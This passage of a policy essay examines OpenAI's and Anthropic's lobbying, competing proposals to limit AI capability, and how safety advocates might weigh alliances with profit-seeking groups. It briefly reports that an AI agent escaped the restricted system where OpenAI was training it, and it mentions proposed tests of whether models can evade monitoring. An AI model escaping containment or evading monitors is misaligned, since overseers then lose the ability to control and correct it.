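OpenAI faced the same complaint in 2026. In April it published a paper of policy ideas for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In September six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety practices. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

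A company can't easily use regulation to shut out rivals while also trying to avoid regulation itself. To shut out rivals, it should lobby for binding rules with low thresholds, whereas to avoid regulation it should prefer voluntary commitments, high thresholds and a weak federal law that replaces state laws. OpenAI's record since 2023 looks much more like an effort to avoid regulation. Anthropic's record fits neither aim very well, since the company has backed binding rules that exempt small companies.

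### The proposal to limit capability

Late in 2026 the two companies began arguing in public about how to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers base shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, so a limit on perplexity also limits loss.

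In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Brockman had meanwhile given money to a group that fights state laws containing some of those details.

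Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it is fixed in pretraining and does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores a model's overall ability. The last column below adds a hypothetical limit of 0.89.

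| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score | With a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Blocked |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also objects that companies could adapt to the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, a company could change its training so that its loss looked worse without weakening the model. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

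Kaplan would track loss and add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research.

### Whom each measure would favour

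| Measure | Whom it would restrain most | Whom it might favour |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on perplexity | Companies with the best pretraining | Companies good at reinforcement learning, and followers still below the limit |
| Limit on an overall capability score | The company with the most capable model | Followers, and whoever chooses the tests in the score |
| Tests of evading monitors | Companies with weak monitoring | Companies with large safety teams |
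| Waiting period before internal use | Companies whose own models speed up their research most | Companies that rely on them less |
| Auditors inside companies | Small companies, if they pay a fixed cost | Large companies |

OpenAI has done well before under conditions similar to the limit it proposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress came from other sources. But its pretraining has improved sharply since then, so a limit set today could restrain OpenAI as well.

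Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, a limit could at most halve their pace. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead when it reaches the limit, and its rival is still well below. Over the next year the leader, at half pace, makes six months' worth of progress and the rival makes 12. The lead shrinks to six months, so a leader that asks for this kind of limit is arguing against its own interest.

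A pause that applies to everyone, by contrast, preserves the lead. It could also save the companies a lot of money. If two developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to win customers from each other, agreeing to wait a year would let both keep their customers and postpone the spending. Competition authorities exist partly to stop rivals from making such agreements. But anyone who sincerely feared a race to build dangerous AI would want the same agreement, so the fact that a company would profit from it doesn't show why the company wants it.

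Karpf's objection is therefore serious. He grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that Anthropic is asking for a slowdown while it is winning. He also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Outsiders would at least need to choose the limit and check that it applies to the leading company.

The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their essays are. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where it stands, and Kaplan has now taken the same risk. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. These sacrifices are real but fairly small. OpenAI's pause also came after an AI agent escaped from the restricted system where OpenAI was training it, so the company had its own reasons to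 stop and investigate.

### A transparency law and a licence against the eight features

| Feature | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Catastrophic risks from models above a computing threshold that may be out of date | Projects above a threshold it didn't specify |
| 2. Human comparator | Fits badly, since no human does the same job | Fits badly for the same reason |
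| 3. Route to approval | Not needed, because companies may release models without permission | A licence, but with no stated test |
| 4. Milder means | Is the milder option | Suggested voluntary steps first |
| 5. Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | A new agency, which would need experts from the industry |
| 6. Who gets paid | Nobody obvious | Licensed companies, if the licence keeps others out |
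| 7. Review date | A state department recommends changes to the definitions every year | None |
| 8. Against-interest backers | Anthropic, at little cost to itself | OpenAI, unless it expected to gain from the barrier |

SB 53 looks much less like rent-seeking than the licensing proposal. It may also protect people less, because a company can comply by publishing a poor safety plan and following it. If the worst accidents would be irreversible, licensing could be worth some loss of competition.

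A legislature could require AI developers to hold a licence and still remove much of the advantage that licensing gives incumbents. It could publish the tests in advance, set a deadline for each decision, and have an independent laboratory run the tests at public expense for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. If five such companies applied each year and each set of tests cost $10 million, the total would be $50 million a year. The large developers could pay this through their own licence fees, and if any still supported the law, their claim to be motivated by safety would be more credible.

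## How safety advocates should deal with allies who profit

Most people who want limits on AI worry about their children, their jobs or their electricity bills rather than catastrophe, and some of them would profit from the limits. Those who fear a catastrophe and want AI companies tested or licensed need the others' votes but disagree among themselves about how closely to work with them.

### Four policies

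One policy is to accept any ally. A writer for Waging Nonviolence (2025) wanted campaigners to link the Hollywood writers' strike and wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings about human extinction. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends going to unions, churches and town halls, where people may share a fear of concentrated power even if their reasons differ. The best argument for this policy is that legislators need votes, and few voters will ever study how a model might escape human control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that specialists raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn public anger into political action.

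Another option is to cooperate bill by bill, working with a union on one law and against it on the next. This lets advocates judge an ally's demands by the text of each bill instead of guessing at its motives. Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) comes close to this policy. He thinks people who want to pass a good bill should emphasize the reasons that really matter, while giving people with other concerns a reason to support it.

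A third policy is to act in parallel without working together. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht prefers separate organizations that each speak for one group, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His model is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned for laws on child sexual abuse material. A group with one narrow issue is hard for a larger movement to take over, and its blunders don't discredit everyone else.

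The strictest policy is to oppose rent-extracting rules even when they would slow AI. Critics of regulation hold this position most openly, and they applied it when they attacked New York's original chatbot bill. Safety advocates have a moral reason to join them, because a tenant who loses her home after a ban denies her legal help gets nothing in return if the ban also slows AI research a little. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, which discusses AI companies that race ahead because they trust themselves, Vitalik Buterin (2026) defends the principle of treating others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Under that principle, safety advocates may support a harmful rule for the sake of their larger cause only if everyone else may do so for theirs.

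Bans on AI in law, medicine and therapy may not slow dangerous research much. Suppose they cut AI companies' revenue by 5%, and the companies cut spending on new models by the same share. If that spending doubles every year, it would reach any given level about 27 days late. The bans also wouldn't make anyone check whether a model can help to design a pathogen.

### What an ally's clause costs

Suppose safety advocates have drafted a bill that requires outside tests of frontier models and would be worth $100 million a year to the public. They think it has a 20% chance of passing without allies. That is fairly optimistic, since about 12% of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 were enacted (131 of 1,134), according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One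 AI Rulebook* (2026).

A lawyers' association offers support that would raise the chance to 40%. In return it wants a clause that bans chatbots from giving legal advice, which would cost the public $30 million a year.

Without the association, the bill's expected value is 20% of $100 million, or $20 million a year. With it, the expected value is 40% of $70 million, or $28 million, so the alliance pays. It would stop paying if the clause cost more than $50 million. More generally, if the bill is worth V, the clause costs c, and the ally raises the chance of passing from p to q, the alliance pays when

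q × (V − c) > p × V, or c/V < 1 − p/q.

A bill that already had a 35% chance could therefore afford to lose only an eighth of its value for the same ally.

The advocates also hope to pass three more bills later, each with the same value and the same 20% chance. If legislators remember them as the people who tried to stop chatbots from helping tenants, the chance for each later bill might fall to 16%. The advocates would then lose 4% of $100 million on each bill, or $12 million in total, making the alliance worth less than working alone. A fall of about 2.7 percentage points per bill would cancel the gain.

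| Choice | Chance of passing | Yearly value if it passes | Expected value | Expected value after lost credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Alliance, with a ban on legal advice from chatbots | 40% | $70 million | $28 million | $16 million |
| Alliance, with a ban on chatbots posing as lawyers | 35% | $100 million | $35 million | $35 million |

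The last row assumes that the association would accept a narrower clause and lobby a little less hard for it. The advocates should try for this before choosing between the other two. They also need to know what the association will do if they refuse. If it would fight the bill and cut the chance of passage to 10%, refusing would leave them with $10 million, and even the bad alliance would be better.

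Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people will object that $100 million is far too low. If each of the four bills were worth $10 billion, the ban on legal advice would hardly affect the total. The alliance would be worth about $2.8 billion after the loss of credibility, compared with $2 billion for working alone. People who agree that a ban is harmful can still disagree about the alliance, probably because they value the bills differently. But reasoning from such large stakes is dangerous, because it would justify accepting almost any clause that left the tests intact. A clause that weakened the tests would matter however large the stakes, because if it halved their value, doubling the bill's chance of passing would gain nothing.

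### Actors and SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophes. In September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others in entertainment urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). SAG-AFTRA's president and its chief negotiator were among them. The union also wrote to Newsom, as did a feminist group, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

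The timing is evidence about whether allies leave once they get what they want. A week earlier, Newsom had signed bills that gave actors more control over digital copies of themselves. The entertainers thanked him for those bills and then asked him to sign SB 1047, which they said was "about protecting everyone". Signing a letter takes little effort, and a union that expects more fights over AI has reason to keep its allies. Still, the bill did little for actors' pay, and they supported it without getting a damaging clause in return. The union was still involved in June 2026, when its delegates to the convention of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, spoke for resolutions on global AI standards as well as the NO FAKES Act, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026).

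Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days after the entertainers' letter. Meta, OpenAI and several prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that with bills like this one, the decision can depend on "who the last person on the call was". Nobody can tell from one veto whether the entertainers improved the bill's chances.

### The fight over state AI laws

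In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed him, according to Mowshowitz. Public Citizen counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups among the opponents. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders rallied other Republican governors against the ban, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son Sewell Setzer killed himself after months of talking to chatbots, wrote that the ban would give companies a licence to sell dangerous products.

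Cruz then tried to win over part of this coalition. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to protect child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. But Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) explains that even the protected laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a vague phrase that critics expected to cause many lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought the deal would still have outlawed "anything that would help where it counts", by which he meant rules on catastrophic risk.

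Blackburn backed out of the deal, which would have given something to musicians and children's groups but nothing to people worried about catastrophe. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, Senator Maria Cantwell had argued that the compromise did nothing for children or consumers either, so the alliance may have held partly because the offer was poor. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That tally exaggerates the opposition, because the ban's supporters seem to have switched sides to save face once they knew they would lose.

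Mowshowitz welcomed the result but disliked the debate, in which hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk. He points out that blocking a bill takes a different coalition from passing one. Opponents only have to agree that the bill is bad, so no ally gets to add a clause. Accepting any ally makes the most sense when the goal is to block a bill, at least until somebody offers a compromise.

The administration kept making offers to the same groups. After Congress left a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill too, Donald Trump signed an executive order against such laws, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports. The order called for national legislation that would protect children, copyrights and communities and prevent censorship. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the order's list of state laws that this legislation should spare. The list includes laws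 on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, regards these promises as a concession to the groups that had beaten the ban twice (*How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, 2026). He complains that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 left payment for AI training to the courts and spared only general laws on child protection, so states couldn't make companies test a chatbot before releasing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* defends the same provision as the right balance between state and federal power. If Carson is right, allies who accept an exemption in place of a law may get neither the protection they were promised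 nor the law they gave up.

Opponents of a national override have kept gaining ground. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft became the FRONTIER Act, and in November Representative Lori Trahan announced that it would now let stronger state laws survive.

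### The "not a safe AI company" statement

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The signers include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

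They disagree even about one of the charges they signed, which is that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) explains that Verdon fears Anthropic will trap its competitors in safety requirements. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Both could sign because the statement proposes no law, so they never had to settle whether Anthropic wants too much regulation or too little. If they tried to write a bill together, they would probably disagree from the start.

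More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic began selling shares to the public the day after the statement came out and raised over $81 billion, a record. The signers may have hoped to damage Anthropic's reputation over a longer period, and it is too early to tell whether they have.

Some signers have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's, and Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, whose members want payment when AI companies train on their books. Many others are professors with nothing obvious to gain. Anyone can check some of the charges, regardless of who signed, by comparing them with Anthropic's lobbying and its published safety policies.

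### Where alliances go wrong

Allies who profit may shape the details of a rule, as Eastern coal producers did with the scrubber mandate, or leave once someone pays them, as Universal and Warner did. Advocates can partly predict who will leave by asking whether an AI company could settle the ally's complaint by paying them. Payment could settle a record company's complaint, but probably not Megan Garcia's.

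Supporting a broad ban can also discredit a narrow safety rule. In September 2026, people on Twitter were accusing those who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups were promoting this accusation. Johnston isn't neutral, since he signed the November statement and runs a group that campaigns against AI companies, but he concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. If a safety group has helped lawyers to ban chatbots from answering tenants' questions, its accusers will have a real example to cite.

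Leicht worries more about a movement losing its original purpose. Useful safety rules change with the technology, but large movements stick to simple demands. A movement built around regulating models trained with 10²⁵ calculations would already be out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths and see what worked. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, so a mixed movement may shift towards goals whose results its members can see, such as saving jobs.

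People who favour alliances reply, reasonably, that a cause with no money behind it rarely lasts long enough to pass a law, and that opponents such as Leading the Future are well funded. CCIA can send staff to fight state bills one at a time. Its economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though this rests on CCIA's own assumptions. If safety advocates refuse to deal with anyone who has a financial interest, the lawyers and the AI companies will write the bill without them.

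The record is more mixed than this reply suggests. SB 1047 had famous supporters and still failed. Some of the richest companies in the world backed the ban on state laws, which also failed. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The reply gives advocates a good reason to join the negotiations, but it doesn't justify accepting whatever an ally asks for.

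When advocates want to pass a law, their best default is to cooperate with allies bill by bill. They can work in parallel with allies whose cause is reasonable but has little to do with safety, such as musicians who want to be paid when AI is trained on their music. To block a bad bill, they can accept almost anyone's help, as in 2025. They should oppose rules like New York's original chatbot bill, which would have harmed the public without making frontier AI safer.

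### Five working practices

Advocates should draft their own bill before they look for allies. They can then compare each proposed change with their draft and estimate its downsides, instead of arguing about who wanted it. Allies may resent being handed a finished bill, so it helps to leave some questions open, such as which agency should enforce it, but the draft should settle the purpose of the tests.

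Advocates should also announce in advance which clauses they will refuse. A workable rule would be to refuse any restriction that reaches well beyond the hazard, or that keeps out an AI system that performs better than the people it would replace. Under this rule, they would refuse the lawyers' ban on legal advice, which fails both tests, but accept a ban on posing as a lawyer. An ally is less likely to take a refusal personally if the same rule applied to the last ally. Advocates will lose some support this way, but in the example, the better clause raised the bill's expected value even though its chance of passing fell from 40% to 35%.

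Everyone in a coalition should disclose their funding and interests, including the safety groups, and so should people who defend Anthropic. The November statement lists its signers' jobs but not their shareholdings or grants, and listing these beside each name would have answered some of the suspicion. According to Dellinger, Hendrycks said that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. Outsiders can't check this, but they could judge it better if every safety group, including those that didn't sign, published how much of its money comes from AI companies and their shareholders.

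A sincere ally loses very little when advocates ask for a route to approval and a review date. Therapists who think chatbots mishandle suicidal people should be happy to help design a test for it. Review dates also help with Leicht's problem of outdated demands, because a legislature can change a threshold without anyone having to admit defeat. The risk is that the industry will know exactly when to send its lobbyists. For a rule against catastrophes, it is safer to require a public report and a vote on changes than to let the rule expire automatically.

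The hardest practice is to say publicly that an ally's clause is unjustified. Advocates can still support the bill if it is worth passing as a whole, but they should name the bad clause and explain the harm it would do. The ally will be annoyed and may drop out, but legislators will find the advocates' other warnings easier to believe after seeing them criticize someone whose help they needed. In the example, the advocates lost four percentage points on each later bill by backing the ban on legal advice. If speaking out cut that loss to two points, the value of the alliance would rise from $16 million to $22 million, slightly more than the value of working alone.
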